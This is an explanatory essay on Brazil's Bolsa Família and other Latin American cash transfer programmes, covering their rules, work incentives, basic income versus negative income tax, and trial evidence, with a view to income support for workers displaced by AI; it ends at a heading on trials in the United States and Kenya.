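# What Latin American Cash Transfers Teach About Income Support After Automation

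## How Latin American cash transfers work and what automation would ask of them

A conditional cash transfer is a regular payment to poor families who meet conditions such as school attendance and vaccination. Latin American governments began making such payments on a national scale in the late 1990s, and by the mid-2010s about a fifth of the region's people lived in families that received one. The largest programme is Brazil's Bolsa Família ("family grant"). In November 2026 it paid 19.07 million families an average of R$783.63 (about $150) each, according to PortalR3's *Bolsa Família* (2026).

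People discussing AI bring up these programmes because they are among the longest-running and largest examples of states making monthly payments to working-age people who have no claim on social insurance. A government whose citizens were losing their wages to AI might have to do something similar, though how similar depends on what the programmes do and for whom.

A targeted transfer goes only to people who meet a test, usually of low income, while a universal one goes to everybody. A government can target a payment without attaching conditions, or attach conditions to a payment that every family gets. Universal basic income is a regular, equal payment to every resident, with no test or conditions. *Income support and social protection in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a 2023 volume by Santos Garcia, Farías and Robles for ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for the region,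 lists five features of a basic income: it is a cash transfer, periodic, individual, universal and unconditional. Bolsa Família meets only the first two, because it pays families, tests their income and sets conditions.

### How the programmes arose

Mexico's federal government started PROGRESA in poor villages in 1997. The program replaced subsidies on staple foods and paid mothers if their children went to school and the family attended clinic visits. Later governments extended it to cities and renamed it twice, as Oportunidades and then Prospera, before closing it in 2019.

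Brazil's version began locally in 1995, when the city of Campinas and the Federal District around Brasília started paying poor families to keep their children in school. A federal school grant followed in 2001, and in 2003 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva merged it with three other federal benefits to make Bolsa Família. The programme's only interruption was between 2020 and 2022, when, according to a ministry study on gov.br, the government replaced it first with an emergency payment and then with a successor called Auxílio Brasil. Bolsa Família returned in a new form in 2023.

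Other countries adapted the idea to their existing benefits. Ecuador attached school and health conditions to an existing cash grant in 2003 but did not enforce them. Uruguay ran a temporary emergency grant from 2005 to 2007 and then enlarged its family allowances. In 2009, Argentina extended its child allowance for registered employees to the children of unemployed and unregistered workers.

The table gives the scale of five programmes. Only Brazil's figures are current. Those for Mexico and Ecuador are based on *Conditional Cash Transfers*, Ariel Fiszbein and Norbert Schady's 2009 survey for the World Bank, and those for Argentina and Uruguay are round numbers for the mid-2010s. The figures are therefore only good for comparing orders of magnitude.

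| Programme | Who can enter | Typical payment | Coverage | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: Bolsa Família (2026) | Registered families with income up to R$218 per person a month | At least R$691 per family a month, about R$777 on average | 19.1 million families | 1.2–1.25% (projection for 2027) |
| Mexico: Oportunidades (late 2000s) | Families that a household survey scores as poor | About a fifth of household consumption | About a fifth of the population | About 0.5% |
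| Ecuador: Bono de Desarrollo Humano (late 2000s) | Families below a cut-off on a poverty index | Flat sum, $30 a month from 2007 | About 40% of the population | About 0.5% |
| Argentina: Asignación Universal por Hijo (mid-2010s) | Children of unemployed, unregistered and domestic workers | Monthly sum per child, with 20% held back until the family proves schooling and check-ups | Nearly 4 million children | About 0.6% |
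| Uruguay: Asignaciones Familiares, Plan Equidad (mid-2010s) | Families with children that score as vulnerable on an index | Monthly sum per child, higher at secondary school | Nearly 400,000 children | About 0.4% |

### Effects on poverty, schooling and health

The programmes have a good record against their own goals. ABC News' *Brazil's Lula announces 15% increase in flagship welfare payments* (2026) mentions thousands of academic studies of Bolsa Família alone, whose findings include significant reductions in poverty, inequality and infant mortality. Pedro Souza and colleagues at Ipea, the federal government's research institute, estimated in 2019 that the programme had cut extreme poverty by 25% and poverty by 15% in 2017. They also credited it with about a tenth of the fall in income inequality between 2001 and 2015. They subtracted the transfer from recipients' incomes and counted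 the poor again, which assumes that families would have earned the same without it. Bolsa Família now costs more than twice the share of GDP it did then, so its effect on poverty is probably larger now.

The schooling evidence is firmer, because Mexico brought villages into PROGRESA in random order. T. Paul Schultz found in *School Subsidies for the Poor* (2004) that enrolment over the first eight grades rose by 3.4 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points among girls who had just finished primary school, the stage at which girls had been dropping out. To study health, Davide Rasella and colleagues compared 2,853 Brazilian municipalities in a 2013 *Lancet* paper. Deaths of children under five were 17% lower where Bolsa Família had covered most of the poor for several years, and deaths from malnutrition were 65% lower. The study was observational, and municipalities that enrolled the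 poor quickly may also have run better clinics, although Rasella's team adjusted for several such differences.

None of these results concerns people who had lost a good wage.

### Bolsa Família's rules since October 2026

Congress set the current framework in *Lei nº 14.601, de 19 de junho de 2023*, which has since been amended. Weeks before a presidential election, Lula signed a decree raising the amounts by 15% from October 2026.

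A family starts by registering in the Cadastro Único, Brazil's national register of low-income households, which the government uses to decide who receives benefits. Municipal staff at social assistance posts record who lives in the household and what they earn. Under the *Decreto nº 12.064, de 17 de junho de 2024* (2024), participating municipalities must identify families in poverty, register them and keep their records up to date. The federal government now also updates records by matching the register against other official data, as the social development ministry's *Informe Bolsa Família 107* described in early 2026.

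One such source is the CNIS, a federal database with more than 80 billion entries on formal employment, income and social security benefits. According to BC Notícias, the government removed 237,897 families in September 2023 after matching their records against the CNIS and finding income above the limit, while 550,000 other families joined that month. The CNIS helps most with formally recorded wages. No federal database records what a street vendor earned last week, so the register still relies on what the family declares for that kind of income.

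Families must then pass an income test. Staff divide the family's total monthly income by the number of members, and the result must not exceed R$218. Income includes a pension-like benefit for poor elderly and disabled people but excludes temporary public benefits and other anti-poverty transfers. The limit did not change when the payments rose, and RedeTV!'s *Benefício do Bolsa Família tem aumento e chega a R$ 691* (2026) still gives R$218 for October. Had the government adjusted the limit for the same inflation as the payments, it would be about R$251, so its real value has fallen by about 13% since March 2023. O Popular's *Decreto de Lula fixa salário mínimo em R$ 1.621 em 2026* reports a minimum wage of R$1,621 a month for 2026. Even one such wage puts a family of seven above the limit.

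The payment then builds up in a fixed order, with the amounts that Peduzzi (2026), in *Bolsa Família é reajustado em 15%; medida vale a partir de outubro*, reports from the decree:

- R$164 for each member of the family;
- a top-up to R$691, if the per-person amounts come to less than that;
- R$173 for each child under seven;
- R$58 for each pregnant woman, each nursing mother and each child or adolescent from seven to 17.

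For a mother with two children, aged four and nine, the three per-person amounts total R$492, the top-up raises this to R$691, and the two child supplements bring it to R$922. The supplements do not reduce the top-up because they are added after it.

Because of the family minimum, a childless couple gets R$691, the same as a person living alone, so two people who register separately can collect twice what they would get together. The authorities know this, and the ministry's *Informe Cadastro Único 86* discusses a compulsory home interview for one-person households, with some exceptions. A December 2024 amendment also requires municipalities to keep to a maximum share of such households in the programme.

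The conditions concern children and pregnancy. Families must keep up prenatal care and the national vaccination calendar, and let health staff monitor the nutrition of children under seven. Children aged four and five must attend at least 60% of school days, and those aged six to 17 who have not finished basic education must attend at least 75%. Law 14.601 bars the authorities from using punitive procedures when a family misses a condition, and requires them to give the family reasonable time to comply before removing it. The law does not require adults to look for work, so any change in employment that the studies find among recipients comes from the money and the income test.

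Caixa Econômica Federal, a state-owned bank, makes the payments. It can automatically open a digital savings account in the name of the person responsible for the family, preferably a woman. In September 2025, that person was a woman in 83.9% of families, according to the ministry's *Informe Bolsa Família nº 95*. Recipients use an app or a debit card, or withdraw cash at lottery shops, cash machines and branches. Caixa is not allowed to deduct old debts from the benefit.

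Brazil is good at paying people already on the list. Payments normally go out over the last ten working days of the month, in order of the last digit of each recipient's social identification number, but the government can change the timetable quickly. Because of El Niño, it shortened the payment period to three days a month until the end of 2026, and in November families in 112 municipalities were paid on the first day under emergency arrangements, according to Agência Brasil's *Caixa começa a pagar parcela do Bolsa Família de novembro* (2026).

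The part of the design closest to the labour market is the "protection rule", which applies when a family's income rises above R$218 per person. According to the ministry's leaflet *Você conhece a Regra de Proteção?* (2026), the family keeps half its benefit for up to 12 months, as long as its income stays at or below R$706 per person. Agência Brasil gives the ceiling as half a minimum wage (R$810.50 in 2026), but that is the legal maximum, and the government may set a lower one. In the leaflet's example, two members of a family of five with no income find minimum-wage jobs. At the wage of R$1,518 that the leaflet uses, the family then has R$607.20 per person, so it still receives half the benefit. Families whose new income is stable, such as a pension, keep the half benefit for only two months. A family that leaves voluntarily or at the end of this period is guaranteed a return if it falls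 back into poverty within three years.

The law calls the benefits a right of eligible families, but it also requires the government to fit the number of beneficiaries to the budget. A family can therefore qualify and still have to wait for benefits. In ordinary years this may be a nuisance, but if a great many families became poor in the same year, the budget limit could determine who received anything, unless Congress voted more money.

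### Relieving poverty and replacing wages

Could transfers like these, targeted or universal, support people whose work AI takes over? Bolsa Família exists to relieve lasting poverty, while mass displacement would require replacing wages, many of them earned by people who were never poor. The two tasks differ in who is paid, how much, for how long, and whether there are jobs to return to.

Who receives a transfer depends largely on the split between formal and informal work. A formal job is registered, so the state can see it, and both employer and worker pay social security contributions. Informal work is everything else, including unregistered domestic service, street selling, odd jobs and much self-employment. Santos Garcia and colleagues put informality at 48.1% across 20 countries of the region in 2022, and 24.1% of people with work in Latin America were living in poverty in 2021. More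 people there have a job and still need a transfer than readers in richer countries may expect.

Unemployment insurance is the usual answer to a lost wage, but its coverage in Latin America is limited. Only eight countries in the region had it when the ECLAC volume appeared. Around 2020, 12.5% of the region's unemployed received any cash benefit, compared with 51.3% in Europe and Central Asia. Before the pandemic, most informal workers received neither social insurance, which required contributions they had not made, nor cash transfers, which went to poorer people. A displaced office worker could also be left without either once any insurance ran out, since they may have a partner who still earns and may never have had a reason to enter the Cadastro Único. Bolsa Família bases eligibility on how little a family has, regardless of how much it has just lost.

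The replacement rate, which is income support as a share of lost earnings, shows the gap in amounts. Suppose a clerk who supports a partner and a nine-year-old loses a job paying three minimum wages, R$4,863 a month, and the family has no other income. If the family gets into Bolsa Família, it receives R$749, a replacement rate of 15%. For a worker who earned one minimum wage, the rate would be 46%. But if the partner had already been earning the minimum wage, the family would have R$540 per person and would get nothing, whichever wage was lost. The payment depends on the family's size and ages, not on past earnings, so the replacement rate falls as the lost wage rises. A flat payment raised enough to replace the clerk's wage would be several times what most current recipients have ever earned.

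Bolsa Família has no fixed end date for a family that stays poor and keeps its record current, so it suits a long loss of work better than Brazil's unemployment insurance, which runs for three to five monthly instalments. The protection rule and the guaranteed return also suit people who move in and out of jobs, but they apply only to families already in the programme. Someone who becomes poor for the first time has to register and pass the test, and may have to wait for a place. The programme added 390,915 families in June 2026, according to a ministry briefing on gov.br (2026), but it is unclear whether it could take in several times that number in a month.

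Most of the evidence on cash transfers and work comes from places where an adult who wanted work could usually find some, if only informal work at low pay. Evidence that recipients went on working is about labour supply, meaning whether people work or seek work, and for how many hours. It is little guide to a labour market in which employers no longer want what those people do. The conditions attached to transfers also assume that jobs will be available. One of Bolsa Família's legal aims is to help break the passage of poverty from one generation to the next, partly by keeping children in school. That works if schooling leads to better-paid jobs, but AI may take over some of the jobs that schooling used to lead to.

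How much this last difference matters depends on how long displaced workers stay out of work. If most people who lose work to AI find other work within a year or two, perhaps at lower pay, a temporary benefit that is easy to rejoin would cover much of the need, and Brazil's rules already contain a rough model of one. If the work does not come back, the state would be paying for decades, and a transfer meant to supplement low earnings would have to serve as a person's whole income.

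## What economic theory predicts about transfers and work

A cash transfer can change how much people work in two ways. A family with more money can afford to work less, whatever the rules of the benefit, and economists call this the income effect. If the benefit also shrinks as the family earns more, work pays less than the wage suggests. The withdrawal rate measures that loss, as the share of each extra real of earnings that goes in reduced benefit. Both appear in a simple budget equation:

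net income = earnings + benefit − tax − benefit lost

If a street vendor who earns R$1,000 a month starts to receive R$200 with no income test, she still earns as much per hour, so any cut in her hours is a pure income effect. If the government instead pays R$200 to people with no earnings and 20 centavos less for each real earned, the vendor gets nothing at R$1,000, so she is no richer. But halving her hours would now cost her R$400 instead of R$500, because she would receive a R$100 benefit. The withdrawal rate can therefore discourage work even among people who receive no benefit.

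If people value free time, the income effect of a transfer should make them work somewhat less, but theory does not predict how much less. Very poor people might even work more, since cash can pay for the bus fare, childcare or stock they need before they can earn anything. The tax that funds the transfer makes other people poorer, which gives them a reason to work more, so the income effects partly cancel out across a whole country. The effects of tax rates and withdrawal rates do not cancel out, because both reduce the gain from working.

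Below Bolsa Família's entry limit of R$218 per person, a family's benefit does not depend on its income, so the withdrawal rate is zero. A family of four can earn R$872 a month and keep the full benefit. One more real would put it over the limit, and without any protection it would lose the whole benefit.

### A family of four and a minimum-wage job

At the October 2026 rates reported by Agência Brasil, a couple with no earnings and two children, aged eight and 12, would receive R$807, close to the programme's average. This consists of four per-person amounts totalling R$656, a top-up of R$35, and two child supplements of R$58 each. If one parent took a formal job at the minimum wage of R$1,621, the family would have earnings of R$405 per person. The parent would pay no income tax. The calculation omits the 7.5% social security contribution and the family allowance for low-paid formal employees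 because they roughly offset each other.

If the family loses the benefit all at once, the equation gives an income of 1,621 + 807 − 0 − 807 = R$1,621. This is only R$814 more than it had without the job, so the lost benefit offsets about half the wage.

The protection rule softens this by letting a family with an income of up to R$706 per person keep half its benefit for 18 months. The social development ministry sets these terms in an order, MDS (2023). The ministry's leaflet still gives 12 months, a figure replaced by an amendment of 9 June 2026. In the example, the family keeps R$404 and has R$2,025 a month while the rule applies.

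Suppose instead that a universal payment gives every resident R$200 a month, funded by a flat tax on all income. If income averages R$2,000 per person a month, a round figure close to what Brazilian household surveys find, the tax rate has to be 10%. The family receives R$800 whether or not anyone works and pays R$162 in tax on the new wage, which leaves it with R$2,259.

| Rule | Net income without the job | Net income with the job | Gain from the job | Share of the wage lost |
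|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of the benefit | R$807 | R$1,621 | R$814 | 50% |
| Protection rule, first 18 months | R$807 | R$2,025 | R$1,218 | 25% |
| Protection rule, afterwards | R$807 | R$1,621 | R$814 | 50% |
| Universal payment and 10% tax | R$800 | R$2,259 | R$1,459 | 10% |

The universal payment looks best for this family partly because richer households pay for it. Someone living alone on R$5,000 would pay R$500 in tax and receive R$200. The 10% rate depends on the tax authority being able to tax all income, including the street vendor's.

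### How long the protection lasts

The length of the protection has changed twice in little more than a year. The rule began in 2023 with a two-year limit and an income ceiling of half a minimum wage per person, according to Tribuna de Minas' *Ministro afirma que governo quer tirar medo de assinar carteira de trabalho*. In mid-2025 the ministry cut the period to 12 months and set the ceiling at R$706, a figure that MDS's *Informe Bolsa Família 80* ties to an international poverty line. Families already under the rule by May 2025 kept their two years, the news site sb24horas reported. By that autumn, many earlier entrants had reached the end of their 24 months, and MDS's *Informe Bolsa Família 97* (2025) describes November as the second month in a row with many such exits.

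The fixed ceiling matters when both parents work. If each earns the minimum wage, a family of four has exactly half a minimum wage per person, so it could have kept half its benefit under the old ceiling. At today's minimum wage, that is R$810.50 per person, which is above the fixed ceiling of R$706, so the family loses its whole benefit as soon as both parents have formal jobs.

Lengthening the period makes less difference than the political argument over it might suggest. If the job in the example lasts three years, the family loses an average of 37% of the wage under the 18-month rule, compared with 41% under the 12-month rule and 33% under the original two years. When the protection ends, the family has R$1,621, less than the R$1,679 it could have had before the job from R$872 in declared casual earnings plus the full benefit. A parent who looks ahead to the nineteenth month, when the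 protection is gone, may therefore hesitate to accept the job even if the offer looks generous at first.

The risk of losing a new job can also discourage people from taking it. A family that leaves the program for work gives up a secure R$807 a month, and if the job ends after the benefit has stopped, the family loses that amount for every month it waits to return. The minister quoted by Tribuna de Minas spoke of removing the fear of signing a formal contract. Keeping former recipients on the Cadastro Único and giving them priority if they need to return should reduce that fear and cost the government little when the job lasts.

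Tribuna de Minas' *2,26 milhões de família vão perder metade do benefício do Bolsa Família* counts 2.26 million families on half benefit in July 2026, roughly one recipient family in eight. That shows how many families the half-benefit rule covers, but some of them would have taken the same jobs without it.

The period became an issue in the presidential campaign of October 2026, when Flávio Bolsonaro's team proposed two years. VEJA's *Promessa de Flávio aumenta prazo de proteção a beneficiários do Bolsa Família* (2026) presented this as a longer protection rule. But according to Sputnik Brasil's *Flávio Bolsonaro planeja limitar permanência no Bolsa Família a 2 anos* (2026), the campaign had not said whether the two years would start when a family found work or when it joined the programme. Counting from when a family found work would reward taking a job, while counting from when it joined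 would put a time limit on the benefit itself, even for families who found no work.

### Why a transfer can reduce formal work but not total work

So far the parent has chosen between a formal job and no job. In Latin America, the parent can usually also do similar work informally. Santos Garcia and colleagues point out that workers in the region move between formal and informal jobs at various points in their lives.

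The law also counts informal earnings, but the state mostly relies on families to declare them. A parent who hides pay from an informal job keeps the whole benefit as well. Each gain in the table is therefore also the undeclared informal wage that would leave the family with as much cash as the formal job. With sudden loss, an informal job paying R$814, barely half the minimum wage, leaves the family with as much cash as a formal one paying R$1,621. The equivalent informal wage rises to R$1,218 under the protection rule and R$1,459 with the universal payment.

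A parent who chooses an informal job over a formal one may work just as many hours. In that case, formal employment, recorded earnings and government contributions fall, but total work does not change. A study that uses only the formal job register would count this as a loss of employment, while a household survey that asks whether people worked last week might find no effect. Both could be right, so measured effects on formal work should be read alongside surveys that cover informal work.

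The calculation overstates the appeal of informal work in some respects. A formal job also brings a thirteenth month of pay, paid holidays, deposits in a severance fund and pension rights. Hiding income is risky, since MDS lists false or missing information among the grounds for cancelling a benefit. But an employer who avoids contributions can share the saving with the worker, which makes informal work more attractive. The balance will differ from family to family, and theory predicts only that if benefits fall more sharply as visible income rises, some people will move towards income that the state cannot see.

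A universal payment removes the income test, but workers still have an incentive to take informal jobs if a tax on formal wages alone funds the payment. At a 10% tax rate that incentive is weak, but it would grow with the size of the payment.

### Basic income and the negative income tax

The economist Milton Friedman popularised the negative income tax in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). People with incomes below a break-even point receive money from the tax authority, and people above it pay tax. With suitable rates, this gives everyone the same net income as a universal payment combined with a flat tax, even though it looks like a targeted programme.

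Suppose three people earn nothing, R$1,000 and R$5,000 a month, which averages R$2,000. Under the universal scheme, each receives R$200 and pays 10% of earnings. Under the negative income tax, the authority calculates R$200 minus 10% of each person's earnings, then pays the amount if it is positive or collects it if negative.

| Earnings | Universal payment | Flat tax | Net income | Negative income tax | Net income |
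|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R$0 | R$200 | R$0 | R$200 | Receives R$200 | R$200 |
| R$1,000 | R$200 | R$100 | R$1,100 | Receives R$100 | R$1,100 |
| R$5,000 | R$200 | R$500 | R$4,700 | Pays R$300 | R$4,700 |
| Total | R$600 | R$600 | R$6,000 | R$300 paid out, R$300 collected | R$6,000 |

With earnings *y*, payment *G* and tax rate *t*, a basic income and a negative income tax both leave a person with a net income of *y* + *G* − *ty*. At a tax rate of 10%, each person keeps 90 centavos of an extra real under either scheme, so a worker who understands the rules has the same reasons to work. These equal net incomes don't support the argument that basic income is unaffordable because it pays the rich, or that the negative income tax is crueller because it withdraws money from the poor.

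The universal scheme moves R$600 through the budget and the negative income tax only R$300, although the redistribution is identical. A parliament that limits total spending or tax revenue would therefore find the negative income tax easier to pass. Voters may also react differently to a payment that everyone gets than to one that marks recipients as poor.

Timing matters most to someone who has just lost a job. If the person earning R$5,000 is dismissed, the universal payment still arrives the next month. Under a negative income tax, the government first has to find out about the loss, and relying on annual tax returns could delay the payment by a year. Monthly reporting through employers would be faster but would cover only formal employees. Only 44.7% of workers across 15 countries in the region paid into a pension system in 2020, according to Santos Garcia and colleagues, so a scheme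 run through payroll records would start with no monthly information on most workers.

Take-up would probably differ for the same reason. People who have never filed a tax return may not claim the negative income tax payments they are owed, whereas a universal payment requires only proof of identity and a way to deliver the money. Administrators of a universal payment still need to find everyone, and the tax system still needs to measure income, but a mistake about income does not stop the payment.

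Under both designs, the dismissed worker's income falls from R$4,700 to R$200. Replacing more of the lost wage would require a larger payment and therefore a higher tax rate. If the tax funds only the payment, the rate must equal the payment as a share of average taxed income, so a payment worth half the average requires a rate of 50%.

Whether low earners or non-workers should get more depends on how people change their work in response to transfers. Emmanuel Saez showed in *Optimal Income Transfer Programs* (2002) that if people mostly adjust their hours, the best scheme combines a substantial guaranteed income with a high withdrawal rate on low earnings. If they mostly decide whether to work at all, a smaller guarantee with a subsidy for low-paid workers is better. Brazil's protection rule is a step toward the second scheme. But Saez's model has no informal sector, and when people can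 hide their earnings, a high withdrawal rate costs more than it does in the model.

### What changes when the demand for labour falls

The standard argument against generous transfers is that people work less, so society loses the output they would have produced. In a competitive market, an hour of work adds roughly its wage to output. If AI lowers the value of someone's work from R$2,000 a month to R$1,000, society loses half as much output when that person stops working.

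But taxes on wages also fund many transfers. Suppose a 10% tax on average wages of R$2,000 provides R$200 per person, and each 1% cut in take-home pay reduces earnings by 0.25%. The tax then reduces output by about R$50 per person. If wages halve, the same tax reduces output by only R$25, but it also raises only about R$100. To restore the payment, the government must double the rate to 20%, which brings the lost output back to R$50. Lost output is then no lower than before wages fell, and it is twice as large a share of wages. A government can avoid this only by taxing something other than wages, such as profits, land or consumption.

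Formal models of AI and income distribution tend to assume that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined technologies that replace workers and raise the returns to other factors of production. They showed that under plausible conditions a government can tax the windfall gains without discouraging production and compensate the workers who lose. Land is the simplest case, because taxing it does not reduce its supply.

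*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, goes further and asks how a planner who wanted to maximise total wellbeing would assign work and income as machines took over more production. The planner phases out work gradually, starting with people whose work is worth little and who enjoy it least. This is nearly the reverse of welfare systems that put the most pressure to work on people with the lowest earning power.

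The result depends on the planner's powers. A real government cannot observe how much each person likes a job, and it may not be able to tax the owners of the machines. The tax problem could be serious in Latin America. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz warned that labour-saving technology and winner-takes-all markets could favour rich countries at the expense of developing ones. If a Brazilian firm replaces its clerks with a service bought from abroad, much of the money it once paid in taxable wages may leave the country.

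When jobs are scarce, pressure to search has less effect on employment. If ten people compete for one vacancy, pushing one of them to search harder mostly changes who gets it. Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez built this into a model of unemployment insurance in *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2018), and found that benefits should be more generous in slumps when jobs are rationed in this way. They were modelling recessions, which are temporary, but the mechanism would apply for as long as AI left more job seekers than vacancies.

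### Work beyond pay, and the years of transition

One objection to phasing out work is that a job gives people more than money. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Residents had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books, and many lost track of how they spent their days. The villagers had also become very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of poverty, and a generous transfer would remove only the poverty.

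Korinek and Juelfs argue that enjoyment of work alone is no reason to subsidise jobs, because people in their model can keep working even when it earns little. The case for a subsidy is stronger if work also benefits others, for example by keeping communities connected and politics stable, or if people underestimate how much they would miss it. Even then, Korinek and Juelfs argue, other institutions might eventually provide the same benefits more cheaply. Nobody knows how well such institutions would work for a whole population.

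The other objection is that the economy may need human workers for a long time. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled wages as a race between automation, which takes over tasks, and investment in capital, which makes the remaining work more productive. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything, and may fall before then if automation outpaces investment. A government partway through this process would not know which outcome to expect, and employers would still need people for jobs machines could not yet do.

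That makes the withdrawal rate more important when the benefit is meant to replace a good wage. Suppose a displaced clerk who earned R$4,863 receives half of that, R$2,432, and is offered a care job at the minimum wage of R$1,621. If the benefit stops, taking the job cuts the clerk's income by R$811 a month. If half the benefit continues, under a rule like Brazil's, the job adds R$405, a quarter of the wage. Letting the clerk keep the whole benefit would preserve the full gain from working, but the state would then be giving someone with a job more support than it gives most people without one. Paying every resident R$2,432 would avoid that unfairness, but the payment per person would exceed the average income of R$2,000 that would have to be taxed to fund it.

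## Randomised trials of cash payments and work

In theory, extra money makes most people work somewhat less, but the size of the effect has to be measured. The most reliable way to measure it is to choose at random who receives the money. With enough people or villages, recipients and non-recipients are alike on average in everything but the payment. Any later difference in how much they work then comes from the payment or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

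In nearly all the trials below, recipients kept the full payment when they earned more. The results therefore measure the income effect and provide little evidence about withdrawal rates such as those in Bolsa Família's protection rule.

### PROGRESA's 506 villages

Mexico could not enrol every poor village in PROGRESA at once, so the government used the delay to run an experiment. It randomly chose 320 of 506 villages in seven states to start in spring 1998. The other 186 joined at the end of 1999, which gave researchers about 18 months to compare families who received payments with similar families who did not. Officials told the later villages about the payments only two months before they joined, so people there had little reason to change their plans in advance.

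The average payment was 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Skoufias and di Maro (2006), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Adult Work Incentives, and Poverty*, put this at 20% of what families had been consuming. Alzúa, Cruces and Ripani (2010), in *Welfare Programs and Labor Supply in Developing Countries*, calculated 40% by applying the programme's rules to the families in the survey. The lower figure includes families that got nothing because of missed conditions or administrative delays. A family's payment did not shrink if an adult found work. The rules called for a new means test after three years, but in practice officials took more than five.

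Skoufias and di Maro measured the effect on work by comparing the change in employment since 1997 in the early villages with the change in the later ones. They counted as employed anyone who had worked in the previous week, including people who sold things, helped in a family business or looked after animals. They found no lasting effect on men or women. In the first survey after the payments began, men of all ages had moved from self-employment and unpaid family work towards wage jobs, perhaps because the money helped them look for such jobs. A year later the shift had disappeared. Time diaries from June 1999 showed no increase in leisure, although they covered only one day. In *The impact of PROGRESA on work, leisure, and time allocation*, Parker and Skoufias (2000) had also found no significant change in whether adults worked.

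The result is more informative for men than for women. More than 90% of men aged 24 to 55 were working, so a large drop in employment was possible. Fewer than 18% of women in every age group worked, so their employment could not have fallen much.

Skoufias and Parker (2001) found that under PROGRESA, which paid families to send their children to school, more boys and girls aged eight to 17 attended school and fewer worked. This shift complicates the adult results. If a son leaves the fields for school, his parents may work extra hours to replace him, which could hide a fall in adult work that the money would otherwise have caused.

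Families also used some of the money to earn more. Gertler, Martinez and Rubio-Codina (2012) estimated that families consumed 74 centavos of each peso and invested the rest, for example in farm animals, land and small handicraft businesses. One recipient said her family had saved 600 pesos for a chicken coop and a few chickens. Five years later, the family was eating the eggs and sometimes selling chickens. After 18 months, farm income was 9.6% higher in the early villages than in the later ones. Four years after the later villages joined, families in the early villages were still consuming 5.6% more. The 5.6% gap is a direct comparison of randomly assigned villages, while the 74-centavo estimate needs further assumptions.

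Only 2.8% of these households had a loan, nearly always from friends, neighbours or relatives. A small, dependable payment could therefore let a family make an investment it would otherwise have had to put off for years. A displaced office worker with savings or a credit card would probably benefit less from the same sum.

### Nicaragua and Honduras

Nicaragua's Red de Protección Social ("social protection network") also paid about 20% of household consumption, but adults in recipient households did cut their working hours. In 2000 the government randomly chose half of 42 poor rural localities to receive the money. Alzúa and colleagues found that employment was mostly lower in those localities, by up to 2.3 percentage points, though chance could explain the difference. But by the second follow-up survey, the adults in a household together worked about five or six fewer hours a week, or about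 15 fewer in households headed by women.

Single mothers may have had the most reason to give up some badly paid farm work once they could afford to, but this is a guess. With so few localities and so many comparisons, one striking result could also be due to chance. In an earlier analysis using a different statistical method, John Maluccio also found a fall in household hours, mostly in farm work. This makes it less likely that the choice of method produced the result, but the sample is still small.

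Honduras's Programa de Asignación Familiar ("family allowance programme") paid only about 4% of consumption. Alzúa and colleagues found no significant change in employment or hours worked, as one would expect from so small a sum.

Under PROGRESA in Mexico, hourly pay rose by 5–7% among people in eligible households, mainly men. Labour may have become scarcer as children left work, or families may have spent more locally. Either way, PROGRESA changed the village labour market as well as the choices of the families that received it.

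In *Are Conditional Cash Transfers Fulfilling Their Promise?* (2017), Tania Barham, Karen Macours and John Maluccio studied Nicaraguan men ten years after the payments began. The men had been nine to 12 at the start, and those from the localities that started first had learned more at school and earned more as adults. In *Experimental Long-Term Effects of Early-Childhood and School-Age Exposure to a Conditional Cash Transfer Program* (2020), Teresa Molina Millán and colleagues used the Honduran national census from 13 years after that country's programme began. Among non-indigenous people who had been of school age, the programme raised secondary school completion by more than half. It also made young men more likely to emigrate, so part of the return on their schooling may have come from jobs abroad. Mexico's later villages joined so soon that its trial can only compare children whose time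 in the programme differed by 18 months.

### Seven trials reanalysed together

A single trial can easily miss a small fall in work. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2015), in *Debunking the stereotype of the lazy welfare recipient*, therefore reanalysed the raw data from seven trials of government programmes, using the same definitions for all of them. Each trial had to have a comparison group without payments, data on both men and women, and at least 40 randomly assigned villages or other units. The seven programmes were PROGRESA, the Nicaraguan and Honduran programmes, a second Mexican programme called PAL, and programmes in Morocco, Indonesia and the Philippines.

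Six of the seven programmes had no significant effect on employment. In Honduras, employment fell by 3 percentage points, but Ribeiro notes in *Do government income transfer programs tend to discourage work?* that this was significant only at the 10% level. Even if none of the seven programmes had any effect, there would be about an even chance of at least one result significant at that level. None of the seven significantly changed weekly working hours.

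Banerjee and colleagues' estimate for Honduras differs from that of Alzúa and colleagues partly because the two teams used different data. Banerjee and colleagues kept only the municipalities that received cash without extra spending on schools and clinics. They also discarded the survey from before the programme, because interviewers had visited the treatment and control groups at different points in the coffee season.

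They then pooled the five programmes with comparable data, leaving out Honduras and the Philippines. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on employment ran from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. Work within the household, such as on a family farm, fell by about 1 percentage point (significant at the 10% level), and they found no change in work outside the household.

The analysis could have missed a fall in employment of 1.6 percentage points. Roughly half the adults in these surveys were working, so that is about 3% of workers. The standard payment was worth 13.6% of consumption. A 3% fall in employment from a 13.6% rise in income is an income elasticity of roughly −0.2, meaning that employment falls by about 0.2% for each 1% of extra income. An effect of that size would matter little for a programme like PROGRESA, but it could matter a great deal for a payment several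 times larger.

Banerjee and colleagues also estimated the effect of starting a similar programme in another country. For work outside the household, their central estimate was a fall of 0.4 points, but the 90% range went from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 5.6. We can therefore be much more confident that these programmes had little effect on average than that a new programme would have little effect.

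PAL, the second Mexican programme, had no school conditions, so parents had no lost child labour to replace. It did not significantly change employment either. This is evidence against the idea that school conditions were masking a large income effect, but it is weak evidence because PAL paid only about $13 a month.

### Larger payments in the United States and Kenya

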